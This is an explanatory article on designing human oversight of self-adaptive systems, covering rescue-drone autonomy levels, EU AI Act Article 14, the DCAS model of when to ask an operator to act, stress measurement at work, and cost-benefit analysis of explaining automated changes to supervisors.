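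| Execute: release the device | 5: the operator approves | The drone cannot take it back, and the rescuers know where their boat is |
| Execute: launch a replacement drone | 5: the operator approves | People may be standing near the launch site, and a short wait usually costs little |
| Knowledge: set the search area and alert priorities | 1 to 3: people decide, with advice from the software | These are judgments about acceptable risk, and there is time before the mission |

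The example of a drone delivering a flotation device comes from *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (2022), which points out that dropping the device as a rescue boat arrives could hinder the rescue. If the whole delivery is treated as a single adaptation, the drone must either wait for approval before it flies or risk a harmful drop without approval. Separating the flight from the drop lets the drone fly while the operator decides whether to approve the drop, so approval may add no delay. Designers can often split other adaptations the same way, automating the reversible part and requiring approval only for the last step.

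### Silence, overload and conflict

A level of 5 with a time limit is incomplete until the designer specifies what happens when the limit passes. Cleland-Huang and colleagues give more than one answer for doubtful sightings. In one procedure, the system logs the operator's failure to respond and responsibility returns to the drone. In their worked example, a drone that gets no reply decides by itself to track the victim. But in a decision graph elsewhere in the article, the drone takes no action on a sighting of low confidence and low certainty unless the operator confirms it in time. Under that last rule, the drone could fly past someone drowning because the operator was distracted. Tracking seems the better default here, because a mistaken track wastes some battery and the drone can abandon it.

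The system also estimates how busy the operator is. With the weights the researchers use in their example, the workload score is

W = 4N + Σₖ 0.7ᵏ (Lₖ + 2Mₖ + 3Hₖ) + R

Here N is the largest number of drones in the air during a recent period, and Lₖ, Mₖ and Hₖ are the numbers of low-, medium- and high-priority alerts from k time units ago. R is the total time the operator took to answer alerts in that period. Four drones contribute 16 points. A high-priority alert adds 3 points when it appears but only about 1 point three time units later, since 3 × 0.7³ ≈ 1.03. With four drones, one new high-priority alert, another from three time units ago and 5 time units spent answering, the score would be about 25.

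The researchers suggest that when the score passes a threshold, such as 60, a drone could replace its requests for approval with notices, moving from level 5 to level 7 on the scale. This removes a bottleneck, but an operator who is too busy to answer a request is probably also too busy to notice a bad decision in a stream of notices. It might be better to reduce the operator's load first, by delaying a launch or passing a drone to a second operator. Cleland-Huang and colleagues say that the right thresholds and responses are still an open research question, and that they have not validated the model in human studies.

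A level of involvement also doesn't specify whether the human or the system prevails when both act. The researchers learned this when one of their aircraft crashed. A pilot was flying it manually when it raised a critical low-battery alert, and the pilot switched to hover mode to land immediately. The low battery also triggered an automatic return to the launch point, so the aircraft climbed. The pilot overrode the system again but now had to land from much higher up, and the motors failed on the way down. The aircraft would probably have landed safely if the system had prevented the conflict.

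They call this a tug-of-war and compare it with the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in which automatic controls pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Software reacts faster than people, so without intervention it will often prevail. The 2022 paper's simple remedy is to detect the repeating cycle and restrict the drone's autonomy until a person restores it. The 2024 article instead includes each human override in the confidence calculation, so the drone eventually stops reporting a sighting that an operator has rejected. This breaks the cycle, but it could also suppress a correct sighting if the operator was wrong.

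### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some of these choices legal duties. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" AI systems, which include those for listed uses such as recruitment and the operation of critical infrastructure, and those that serve as safety components in certain regulated products. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight should aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

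Article 14 does not prescribe a level. It requires oversight measures that are commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider may build these measures into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and detect anomalies
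- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure

A system at level 6 or 7 can meet these requirements if the supervisor has enough information and time and a working way to stop it. Level 10 would be very hard to defend. Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The user may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, which is level 5 with two approvers. Some law-enforcement, migration, border-control and asylum uses are exempt from this rule.

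The designer of a self-adaptive system has to choose its safe state carefully. A drone in flight, for example, can't safely switch off its motors. Cleland-Huang and colleagues describe a drone near a river whose sensors could misread reflections from the water and trigger an automatic landing in the river. A "stop" button that started the same landing procedure would have the same result. The designer may need different safe states for different places and phases of the mission.

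These duties do not apply yet. They were originally due to start in August 2026 for the listed high-risk uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). A system that takes two years to develop could easily reach the market after its duties start, so its designers should plan for Article 14 now.

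The news site's autoscaler is probably outside the category, and a program that only applies fixed rules may not count as an AI system under the Act. A rescue system could be included, since the listed uses include AI that dispatches emergency services or sets priorities among them. A drone that searches for victims might do either, depending on its exact task, and its makers would need legal advice.

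*Trustworthy “blackbox” Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cabrero-Daniel, Fazelidehkordi and Ratushniak, 2023) goes further than the law, arguing that people should be able to supervise and override self-adaptive systems at all times. Using semi-autonomous mining vehicles as its example, it argues that even totally reliable systems would have to be transparent enough for oversight. It bases this on human autonomy and shared responsibility as much as on preventing errors. This is a position about values, and the paper contains no experiment. It also relied on a draft of the Act, while the adopted text includes the qualification "as appropriate and proportionate". Override "at all times" is also hard to provide in practice. When a drone loses its radio link, nobody can control it until the link returns, so its designers can only decide beforehand what it should do in the meantime.

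### Do levels describe cooperation?

Critics object that level scales record how much the computer does but not what the human and the computer need from each other. For example, an operator who tells a drone that the victim is wearing a red shirt may help the search more than one who approves ten plans, but the ten-level scale does not record this contribution. The US Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, made a related criticism in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) and recommended that the department abandon its debate over how to define levels of autonomy.

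Human-machine teaming addresses this by designing the interaction itself. In the flotation example, *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* contrasts three arrangements. With a human in the loop, the person dispatches the drone, which then requests input on particular tasks. With a human on the loop, the drone starts the delivery and the person can cancel it. In teaming, both contribute information about the victim, the boat and the drone's abilities to reach a joint decision, and either can request help from the other.

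Cleland-Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a 2005 chess match in which two inexperienced players with three PCs beat a less coordinated group of grandmasters and supercomputers. But this is one event, and chess players have time to discuss a move. The evidence from the drones is also limited. The researchers tested some of their models in real flights and others in simulation, all on their own system, and they acknowledge in the 2022 paper that partnerships may look very different in other fields. Neither the chess match nor the drone tests establish that teams built this way find more victims than operators who simply supervise.

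Teaming still requires levels of human involvement. A joint decision needs a rule for what happens when one partner does not reply, and the drone crashed because there was no clear rule about whose action took priority. It is probably most sensible to keep a level for each function and specify alongside it what each side must tell the other, how long the system waits, what it does after that, and whose action takes priority.

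Gil and colleagues' specification for a self-driving car gives an example of such an entry. When the car approaches conditions it cannot handle, it asks a licensed driver to take over. The driver must be in the driver's seat, paying attention, with their hands on the wheel and the radio not loud. The driver has ten seconds to take over, and if the handover fails, the car drives itself to a condition of minimal risk. Their tests checked whether a prototype followed the specification, not whether ten seconds is long enough for a real driver who was reading a moment before.

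## Deciding when the system should ask a person to act

The level of human involvement determines who generally acts, but the same request can make sense at one time and not at another, because the operator may be off site, exhausted or new to the job. Camara, Garlan and colleagues (2016) argue in *Evaluating Trade-offs of Human Involvement in Self-adaptive Systems* that involving operators "should itself be adaptive", because training, attention and ability differ between people and can change within one person. The system therefore needs to estimate how likely the person is to succeed and compare that with what it can do alone.

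The same group had already published a method for making this comparison. *Reasoning about Human Participation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cámara, Moreno and Garlan, 2015) applied it to people who carry out changes and left those who supply information or make decisions for later work.

### A fast change or a better one

Their example is the Data Acquisition and Control Service (DCAS), made by the company Critical Software. DCAS is middleware (software that links other programs and devices) that collects readings from large networks of sensors on wind towers, solar panels and similar equipment. Computers called processor nodes request readings from the devices and send them to a database. The main goal is to process requests as fast as the devices' settings require, and the second is to pay for as few nodes as possible.

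When new devices join the network and the running nodes are full, DCAS needs another node. Automatic expansion switches on a node that someone has already installed and attaches the new devices to it. It cannot move devices that already have a node, so it often leaves some capacity unused. An operator can move them. The operator works out which devices need a place, decides which of them fit on existing nodes, restarts those nodes, and then installs and starts a new one.

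| | Automatic expansion | Operator's expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Extra requests processed per second | 80 | 150 |
| Extra running cost | $1 per hour | $1 per hour |
| Time allowed | 10 seconds | 50 seconds |
| What happens on failure | The study assumes it never fails | Automatic expansion starts and takes another 10 seconds |

Fifty seconds seems very short for that much manual work, and Cámara and colleagues present the fixed costs and benefits as illustrations. But the structure of the choice is realistic. The software is quick and adequate, while the person is slower and less certain to succeed but gets a better result when they do.

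If DCAS chooses the operator, it sends a text message naming the node to install and then waits. This puts the operator in the loop for up to 50 seconds, even if they normally only supervise.

### Opportunity, willingness and capability

Cámara and colleagues predict whether the operator will succeed by adapting a three-part model that Eskins and Sanders developed for analysing security problems.

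Opportunity is whether the person can do the task at all. In DCAS, the system sends the request only if the operator is on site and not busy with something else.

Willingness covers passing influences on whether the person will carry out the task, such as stress and workload. The study uses only stress, on a scale from 0 to 10:

willingness = (10 − stress) / 10

Capability covers the operator's lasting attributes, in this case training, which is scored from 0 to 1. Capability equals 1 if the training score is above 0.8, the score itself if it is from 0.4 to 0.8, and a third of the score if it is below 0.4.

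For an operator who has the opportunity to act, the probability of success is willingness multiplied by capability. Three operators show how this works.

| Training | Stress | Capability | Willingness | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 0.35 | 0 | 0.117 | 1 | about 0.12 |

The first two rows could describe the same expert on an ordinary afternoon and during a crisis. The third describes a calm beginner, who is nearly as unlikely to succeed as the expert in a crisis.

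The researchers chose these formulas to demonstrate the method and did not fit them to measurements of people. Under these formulas, a calm operator whose training score rises from 0.39 to 0.41 becomes about three times as likely to succeed, and one with a score of 0.81 never fails. At a stress level of 10, even the best operator always fails. Real abilities are unlikely to have such sharp cutoffs, so a company that adopted the method would need its own data.

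In the model, DCAS also waits the full 50 seconds whether the operator is too busy to start or starts but gets it wrong. A "decline" button would be an easy improvement. If the operator pressed it after five seconds, automatic expansion could finish 15 seconds after the original request instead of 60.

### Scoring the options with a stochastic game

At a probability of 0.35, whether the system should ask still depends on how much better the operator's result would be and how bad a failed attempt would be.

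Cámara and colleagues model this decision as a stochastic game, in which players take turns and chance affects the result of some moves. One player is the system, including the operator, and the other is the environment. The system tries to maximize its total points, which the environment tries to minimize. The program PRISM-games calculates the highest average total that the system can guarantee, whatever the environment does.

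The points are called utility, and the system earns some at every time step:

utility = 0.8 × (requests per second / maximum requests per second) + 0.2 × (1 − active nodes / maximum nodes)

The weights make performance matter four times as much as cost. Suppose an installation can process at most 1,000 requests per second and have at most five nodes, and now processes 600 with three nodes. It scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56 points per second. Adding a fourth node would raise it to 680 requests and 0.584 points if the expansion is automatic, or to 750 requests and 0.64 points if the operator does it. The operator adds less than twice as many requests as automatic expansion (150 against 80) but more than three times as many points (0.08 against 0.024), because the cost of the new node cancels much of the smaller improvement.

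In the DCAS study, the environment only advances the clock. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a slow network or a second wave of new devices, and the "game" is a calculation of averages for a single decision-maker. The method allows a more hostile environment, which would make the game format more useful.

### When asking the operator is worthwhile

The researchers ran the model for operators across the whole range of training and stress, over 200 time steps each.

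| Policy | Average total utility |
|---|---|
| Always expand automatically | 112.75 |
| Always ask the operator first | 114.66 |
| Choose the better of the two for each operator | 118.17 |

Automation gives a total of 112.75 whatever the operator's level of training or stress. Asking a calm, fully trained operator to act brings the total above 140. The operator is the better choice in 45.12 per cent of the combinations of training and stress, and automation is better in the rest.

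These are shares of a grid, not of working time, so the calculation gives a complete beginner at maximum stress the same weight as a calm expert. In a company that sends only trained people to its control room, the operator would be worth asking much more often.

The boundary between the two choices is more useful than the percentages because it shows how reliable an operator needs to be. The system never selects an operator with training below 0.4, even at zero stress, when the probability of success comes close to 0.4 / 3, or about 0.13. It selects well-trained operators at stress levels up to 8, where the best have a probability of 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. The break-even probability must therefore lie between about 0.13 and 0.2, and is probably close to 0.17. On an evenly spaced grid of 21 training levels and 21 stress levels, 199 of the 441 combinations (45.12 per cent) exceed 0.17.

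Only the first of the three operators in the earlier table, at 0.35, is worth asking. Surprisingly, though, an operator who fails four times out of five can be worth asking.

The main reason is the fallback. The installation with 600 requests per second shows its effect over 200 seconds:

- Automatic expansion is ready after 10 seconds and adds 190 × 0.024 = 4.56 points.
- An operator who succeeds after 50 seconds adds 150 × 0.08 = 12 points.
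- If the operator fails, automatic expansion is ready after 60 seconds and adds 140 × 0.024 = 3.36 points.

A failed request therefore loses only 1.2 points compared with immediate automation, while a successful one gains 7.44. Asking breaks even when the operator's probability of success is 1.2 / (1.2 + 7.44), or about 0.14. Without a fallback, a failure would lose 4.56 points, and the break-even probability would rise to 4.56 / 12 = 0.38. The figures for this installation are invented, but the reasoning is general. A designer who wants to involve people more often can reduce the loss when they fail, as well as train them.

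The result also depends on how the owners weigh performance against cost. With weights of 0.7 for performance and 0.3 for cost, automatic expansion would lower this installation's utility by 0.004 points per second, while the operator's expansion would still raise it by 0.045. The owners should then ask a capable operator or add no node. The 2016 chapter also reports that outcomes may vary with business preferences and with how people are involved.

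### How large is the gain?

Cámara and colleagues report that choosing the strategy case by case gives an average improvement of 8.93 points, which they describe as 7.94 per cent over the automatic approach. This overstates the benefit, because they define improvement in a footnote as the difference between the better and the worse strategy in each case, and automation is the worse strategy in fewer than half of the cases.

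The averages give the fairer comparison. Choosing case by case averages 118.17 points, which is 5.42 points (4.8 per cent) more than permanent automation, at 112.75, and 3.51 points (3.1 per cent) more than always asking the operator, at 114.66. A company can get only one of these gains, depending on which policy it starts from.

An average gain of 4.8 per cent might not justify building and maintaining a model of the staff. However, the whole gain comes from the 45.12 per cent of cases in which the operator is the better choice, and in those cases it averages about 12 points, or nearly 11 per cent. A simple rule, such as asking trained operators who are on site and not busy, might achieve most of this gain without measuring stress, but the study does not test such a rule.

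No real operators took part. The researchers planned live experiments and intended to model people as separate players, since an operator may have motives that conflict with company policy. Errors in the assumed formulas could easily change some decisions. If the formulas overstated everyone's chances by a factor of two, the first operator's probability would be about 0.18 instead of 0.35, and it would hardly matter whom the system chose.

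The study also compares only two ways of combining people and software. A third would be for the system to expand automatically at once and then ask the operator to rearrange the devices. DCAS would have some extra capacity after 10 seconds, and the operator's later success would be a further improvement. This is closer to on-the-loop oversight. It might not always work, since rearranging the devices means restarting nodes that are already in use, but it is worth comparing with the other two wherever the quick change doesn't interfere with the better one.

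### When the automatic change might do harm

In DCAS, automatic expansion always succeeds, so the operator can only improve on it. Many supervisors are instead there to prevent harmful changes. The system then has to weigh the drawbacks of waiting for the supervisor against the harm rate, which is the probability that an adaptation it proposes would be harmful.

On the news site, waiting six minutes for approval loses 288,000 requests if the change is good, while an outage loses about 6.5 million an hour. Suppose a harmful change would cause an hour's outage and the engineer would recognise the fault in 80 per cent of cases. Asking the engineer then saves an average of about 5.2 million requests when the change is harmful and loses 288,000 when it is not, so asking saves requests overall if more than about 5 per cent of changes are harmful.

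Last year's harm rate was only one per cent, so the autoscaler should not normally wait for approval. But suppose that when the database is also responding slowly, one large change in five is harmful. Asking the engineer would then save about a million requests per change on average and lose about 230,000. The autoscaler should therefore wait for the engineer when the database is slow and only send a notice otherwise.

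This calculation depends heavily on the 80 per cent figure. If the engineer recognised the fault only one time in ten, asking would be worthwhile only above a harm rate of about 31 per cent. As with the DCAS operators, the owners need to know how well the person does the job.

### Preparing people before the task

The system may also be able to raise the operator's probability of success, which has so far been treated as fixed at a given moment. Li, Cámara and colleagues (2021), in *Hey! Preparing Humans to do Tasks in Self-adaptive Systems*, study notices that warn an operator of a task before it begins. People who are suddenly interrupted may not understand the context of the new task, and a notice can give them time to focus on it and find out what is going on.

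Garlan and Schmerl (2021), in *Model-Based Explanation For Human-in-the-Loop Security*, describe an extension of the group's formal framework that treats a notice to the operator as one more action the system may choose. It takes into account whether the operator is likely to ignore the notice, how well trained they are, and the state of the system and its surroundings. Like the earlier study, it uses probabilistic reasoning to determine when to send the notice and in what form. The researchers illustrate it with people and robots delivering goods together.

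A notice can change whether the system should ask a person or act automatically. Suppose an operator at the DCAS installation has a 0.10 probability of success, below the break-even of 0.14, and a notice would raise it to 0.25. Asking would then add an average of 5.52 points (3.36 + 0.25 × 8.64), compared with 4.56 from automation. Even if the operator ignored half the notices, the average probability would be 0.175, and asking would still be slightly better. But if the new devices often failed to appear, the operator would learn to ignore the notices, making them less valuable.

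Advance notice works only if the system can predict the task. It can easily announce a planned connection of new wind towers an hour ahead, or the news site's eight o'clock story, but usually not a database fault. In a sudden emergency, the system sends the notice and the request together, and the remaining decision is how much to put in that single message.

*Timing the Message* (2025) examines that problem. Its software monitors what a person is doing, infers what they don't know, and selects a message short enough for them to understand before a failure occurs. The researchers describe each message by its topic, its length and the word at which its meaning becomes clear. The software gives instructions first and adds context only when there is time. For an operator with 50 seconds, "Install node 7; move devices 40 to 60 there" is more useful than a paragraph about the network. A longer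 explanation may still be worth the delay in some cases. Li, Cámara and colleagues analysed such cases in *Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-in-the-loop Self-Adaptive Systems* (2020).

Designers should judge a notice by what people do after receiving it. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026), which reviews research on how cars return control to drivers, cautions that drivers can rate takeover information more highly without understanding the situation better. It also points out that a driver's response is a sequence of actions. A test that stops when the driver touches the wheel would therefore miss part of the handover. An equivalent test for DCAS would measure whether the operator finished the expansion, not just how soon they opened the message.

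### The trouble with measuring stress

The DCAS model requires a number for stress, and there may be no good way to get one, even from a smartwatch, the obvious candidate. A 2025 study by Siepe, Fried and colleagues compared smartwatch data with the feelings that nearly 800 university students regularly reported. For most students, the two measures of stress had "very weak to no associations", according to The Star's *Smartwatches may be getting your stress levels wrong, study finds* (2025). The watches were better at recording sleep. One researcher's explanation, reported in University of Marburg's *New publication about EMA*, is that the watch cannot distinguish stress from pleasant excitement.

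Heart rate may indicate stress somewhat better than a watch's stress score. *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025) reports that the stress score on Garmin watches had only marginal value for predicting how stressed people felt, and that heart rate was more strongly associated with their feelings of stress.

Neither result rules out using such data in a control room. The system has to predict whether an operator will complete a task, not how stressed the operator feels, and a fast pulse might predict mistakes even in someone who feels calm. But showing that would take evidence from people doing the job, whereas the students were going about their daily lives.

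Asking people directly is simpler, but not necessarily more accurate. *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (2022) distinguishes adaptable automation, where operators raise or lower the level themselves, from adaptive automation, where the system does so. The paper cites earlier research showing that people tend to be overconfident and inaccurate when estimating their own performance and workload. They may also have reasons to misreport them. For example, an operator who worries about losing shifts could report a stress level of 3 when 8 would be more accurate.

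Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons (Technology's Legal Edge, *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace*, 2025). According to the law firm Freshfields, the ban applies to inferences from biometric data, including typing patterns, posture and facial expressions.

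The EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work does not cover physical states such as fatigue and pain. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* gives the example of detecting tiredness in airline pilots to prevent accidents. But the ban's safety exception for emotions is narrow. Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025), which discusses the European Commission's draft guidelines, notes that a workplace system for detecting burnout or depression would remain illegal. A camera that checks whether a rescue-drone operator is falling asleep is therefore probably allowed, while one that estimates a wind-farm operator's stress to process more sensor readings probably is not.

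Analysing text instead of faces can still raise problems. According to CMS, the ban does not cover inferring emotion from written text without biometric data. But Mondaq's *Analysis of work related stress using AI* describes a warning from the Italian data protection authority about software that analysed employees' messages and offered employers a combined report on stress. The authority said that employers may not access information about their employees' psychological stress.

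A wrong measurement can also become correct because the system acts on it. In *Towards a Research Agenda for Understanding and Managing Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Weyns, Calinescu and colleagues imagine a care robot that wrongly classifies a person as tired and starts speaking slowly, which tires the person further. Similarly, if DCAS wrongly rated an operator as too stressed to help, it would stop sending requests. The operator would then get less practice, and the low rating might be correct after a year.

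The same research agenda proposes keeping models of people in a component that each person controls, separate from the system they work with. It focuses on people's values, but the idea also suits data about stress. DCAS needs the operator's availability, not their pulse or stress score, and the operator's own device could report whether they are available without revealing why.

For the rest, an employer could use work records. The drone researchers' workload score, for instance, needs no body sensors. Work records could also replace the assumed success formula. If an operator completed 14 of the last 40 requests on time, the estimated chance of success is 0.35, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.22 to 0.50. The whole interval is above the DCAS break-even, so the system can keep asking even though the estimate is imprecise. Three successes in ten requests would not be enough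 to decide, because that interval, about 0.11 to 0.60, includes the break-even.

Such records are also a form of monitoring, and staff should know what they contain and who can read them. Once the system stops asking an operator to act, it collects no further evidence about that operator, so the employer would have to schedule drills to find out whether the person has improved.

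## Giving the supervisor enough information to judge a change

When the autoscaler starts 13 servers, the engineer on the loop has two minutes to cancel. A notice that reads "Starting 13 servers" helps little, because it would read the same whether the cause was a popular story or a database fault. The engineer needs to know what triggered the change, which options the autoscaler rejected, what effect it predicts, how uncertain that prediction is, and how much time remains to cancel.

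### What a useful notice contains

On the night of the database fault, such a notice might contain the following.

| Information | On the news site | What the engineer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Time left | 1 minute 50 seconds to cancel cleanly | Decide whether to investigate first or cancel first |
| Trigger | Requests rose from 800 to 1,800 per second, and pages take three seconds | Look for another cause that fits the same readings |
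| Rejected options | No change, or lighter pages without pictures | Replace the change with a safer one instead of just cancelling it |
| Expected effect | Pages load within one second once the servers are running | Recognise a wrong diagnosis if pages are still slow afterwards |
| Uncertainty | The forecast assumes a healthy database, which the autoscaler does not check | Look at the database |

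The last row would probably matter most that night, and it is the hardest to generate automatically. The autoscaler has no model of the database, so it cannot calculate how likely the database is to be at fault. The designer has to write that assumption into the notice in advance, preferably with a live reading of the database's response time beside it.

This is a general weakness of explanations that draw only on the system's own knowledge. "Traffic rose, so the site needs more servers" is the autoscaler's true reason on both nights, so it would not help the engineer tell a good change from a harmful one.

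Garlan's (2021) presentation of research at Carnegie Mellon University, *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making*, gives a similar list: the system's goal, the chosen plan, the expected results, reasonable alternatives, the reasons for rejecting them, and the consequences of changing the priorities. The last item is a useful addition, since it can show that a plan is bad only because the owners' goals are out of date. The list has no separate entry for the trigger or the time left, which matter less to someone checking a robot's route than to an engineer who has to act before a server boots.

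Supervisors may not use the extra information they are given. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) note in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people in earlier experiments kept agreeing with wrong AI predictions even when the AI explained them. Some researchers attributed this to cognitive biases or poorly calibrated trust, but Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against the benefits. They report scenarios in which explanations did reduce overreliance. If they are right, the engineer is more likely to check the database's response time when it is in the notice than when finding it means opening three other screens.

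### The content, effect and cost of an explanation

An explanation also takes time to read, so the system may do better without one. *Explanations for Human-on-the-loop* (Li, Adepu and colleagues, 2020) treats whether to give one as a decision the system can calculate. Its formal model describes an explanation by its content, effect and cost.

In the autoscaler's case, the content could be the trigger alone or all five rows of the table. The effect is the difference it makes to the engineer, who may understand the change better and judge more accurately how far to trust it. Li, Adepu and colleagues count two kinds of cost, the delay to the system's actions and the chance that the person judges badly. For example, if the database is slow only because it is busy, a notice that stresses the slowness could lead the engineer to cancel a change that readers badly need.

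The system then uses probabilistic model checking, which calculates the likelihood and average value of a model's possible outcomes, to determine when an explanation would improve the system's overall utility. Explaining, like giving advance notice, is an action the system can choose.

*Explanation for Human-on-the-loop* (2020), as the conference programme titled it, was early work, presented as a five-minute talk in the new ideas category. By July 2022, according to Garlan and Schmerl, the group had a journal version that evaluated the framework on "a realistic industrial control system".

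In a companion study, Garlan and Schmerl describe a version of the framework for an adaptive news website that may be facing a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a site with requests to make it unusable. The system decides whether to explain by considering the operator's capability and the resources needed to generate the explanation. This makes sense for the autoscaler too, since 1,800 requests per second could come from an attacker, and the 13 new servers would then mostly serve the attack. The operator's capability matters here because an explanation is more useful to an engineer who can tell attackers from readers.

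These calculations are only as accurate as the figures for how much an explanation improves people's judgment. A designer can measure the delay on the running system, but has to get those figures from people.

### When supervision and explanation are worth their cost

Whether an explanation is worth the delay depends on the harm rate, q. Suppose the system loses 100 points when a harmful adaptation goes ahead and 20 when the supervisor wrongly blocks a good one. Without an explanation, the supervisor catches 50 per cent of harmful adaptations and wrongly blocks 10 per cent of good ones. With an explanation, the supervisor catches 80 per cent and wrongly blocks 5 per cent, but the system loses 2 points to the delay every time.

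Without supervision, the expected loss per adaptation is 100q. With an unaided supervisor, it is 50q from missing half of the harmful adaptations, plus 0.1 × 20 × (1 − q) from wrongly blocking a tenth of the good ones. With an explanation, it is 20q from missed harm, plus 0.05 × 20 × (1 − q) from wrong blocks, plus the 2 points for delay.

| Arrangement | Expected loss | At q = 0.10 | At q = 0.01 |
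|---|---|---|---|
| No supervision | 100q | 10 | 1.0 |
| Unaided supervisor | 2 + 48q | 6.8 | 2.48 |
| Supervisor with explanation | 3 + 19q | 4.9 | 3.19 |

Explained supervision halves the loss when one adaptation in ten is harmful, but more than triples it when only one in a hundred is. If q is the fraction of adaptations that are harmful, the loss is the same with or without supervision when 100q = 3 + 19q, which gives q = 3/81, or about 0.037. Below that rate, delays and wrongly blocked changes add more loss than the supervisor prevents.

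As a system becomes more trustworthy, routine intervention may no longer be worthwhile, even if the supervisor is as skilled as before. At q = 0.01, an explanation that caused no delay would cut the supervisor's loss from 2.48 points to 1.19, but having no supervisor would still be slightly better. A study that finds people judge changes better with an explanation does not show that someone needs to judge every change.

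With these figures, an unaided supervisor is never the best choice. Unaided supervision is better than no supervision only when q is above 2/52 (about 0.038), and at those values explained supervision is better than both. If the owners want someone to supervise the changes, they should also provide that person with explanations.

The break-even also depends on what is at stake. For a supervisor with an explanation, it is

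q* = (d + bB) / (cH + bB)

where d is the cost of delay, b the share of good adaptations wrongly blocked, B the cost of each wrong block, c the share of harmful adaptations caught, and H the cost of each harmful one. If a harmful adaptation cost 1,000 points instead of 100, the break-even would fall to 3/801, or about 0.004, and supervision would be worthwhile at q = 0.01. The same harm rate can be low enough for a news site and far too high for a hospital.

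An average can also hide the cases that need attention, such as changes made while the database is slow. Suppose ten of last year's 200 changes were made while the database was slow, and both harmful changes were among them. The harm rate is then 0.2 for those ten and zero for the rest.

With the point values above, 200 unsupervised changes would lose 200 points, and supervising every change with explanations would lose about 638. If the engineer reviewed only the ten changes made while the database was slow, again with explanations, the expected loss would be 10 × (3 + 19 × 0.2) = 68 points. However, the owners would need much stronger evidence than one year's record before they could treat the other 190 changes as harmless.

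The same arithmetic can help choose between explanations. Suppose the delay from a one-line notice loses only 0.5 points, but the supervisor, with less information, catches 70 per cent of harmful changes and wrongly blocks 6 per cent of good ones. The expected loss is then 1.7 + 28.8q, or 4.58 at q = 0.10, which is lower than the 4.9 for the fuller explanation. The fuller explanation is better only when q is above about 0.13. A sensible design might therefore send one line for most changes and the whole table when the database is slow.

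### Explaining the rejected alternatives

An engineer can judge a plan more easily by comparing it with the best alternative. Garlan presents a method that finds such alternatives automatically, with the example of a robot crossing a building. The robot's planner tries to minimise travel time, collisions and intrusion into private offices, and these aims conflict.

Suppose the chosen route takes five minutes, with 0.2 expected collisions and some intrusion. To find an alternative, the software stops minimising travel time and instead requires it to be less than five minutes. It then finds the best route that satisfies this constraint. The result might take four minutes, with 0.4 expected collisions and much more intrusion. The software repeats this for the other qualities, and it can penalise alternatives that are too similar to the original to show a useful trade-off.

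A template turns the figures into a short explanation. It gives the chosen route and its expected results, then the alternative, what the alternative would improve and worsen, and the judgment that the improvement did not justify the drawbacks. With a similar explanation on the night of the flood map, the news site's editor would have learned that the autoscaler had removed the pictures to save on servers, and could have told it to restore them.

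Garlan reports a user study of this method with 99 participants. The researchers gave each participant a set of preferences, such as a strong dislike of collisions, and then showed a robot's plan. In half of the 48 scenarios the plan was the best one for those preferences, and in the other half the robot was following different preferences. Fifty participants saw only the plan and its expected results, while 49 also saw the alternative and the reason for rejecting it. All participants had to decide whether the plan was the best one for the preferences they had been given.

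Participants with the explanation were "3.8 times more likely to be correct", with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.03 to 7.12. The figure comes from a logistic regression, so it almost certainly refers to odds rather than probabilities. If someone was right half the time without an explanation, they would be right about 79 per cent of the time with one, with an interval from 67 to 88 per cent. This large benefit is close to the improvement from 50 to 80 per cent in the invented example, although the tasks are very different.

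The participants who saw only the plan tended to agree with the robot. Across the study, people were also right less often when the plan did not suit them than when it did. Accepting a bad plan is the more worrying mistake, because a supervisor is there mainly to recognise bad plans, and the explanations seem to have helped prevent it.

The study tested whether a plan matched someone's preferences, and the expected times and collisions in the explanation came from the planner. The database fault is a different problem because the forecast itself is wrong. An explanation could correctly state that 13 servers would be better than lighter pages according to the autoscaler's model, but this would give the engineer no reason to doubt the model. Participants in the study also judged a route on a map, with no outage developing while they read.

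Garlan's group was also working on letting users ask about their own alternatives. A user could ask why the robot did not take a particular corridor, and the software would replan with that corridor required and report the consequences. The user could then refine the question. An engineer would rarely have time for this while servers boot, but it could be very useful the next morning.

Rebekka Wohlrab's part of the same presentation addresses a broader question, how the priorities shape the whole range of possible plans. A robot's owners might give travel time a weight of 0.8 and safety and unintrusiveness 0.1 each, without realising which routes those weights will produce. Her approach generates many plans and uses statistical methods to simplify them:

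- Principal component analysis shows which qualities tend to rise and fall together, and which ones conflict.
- A related method for categories, multiple correspondence analysis, links particular choices to their results.
- Similar plans form groups with names such as "the fast" and "the balanced".
- A decision tree identifies the choices that separate the groups, such as whether the robot passes through a certain location.

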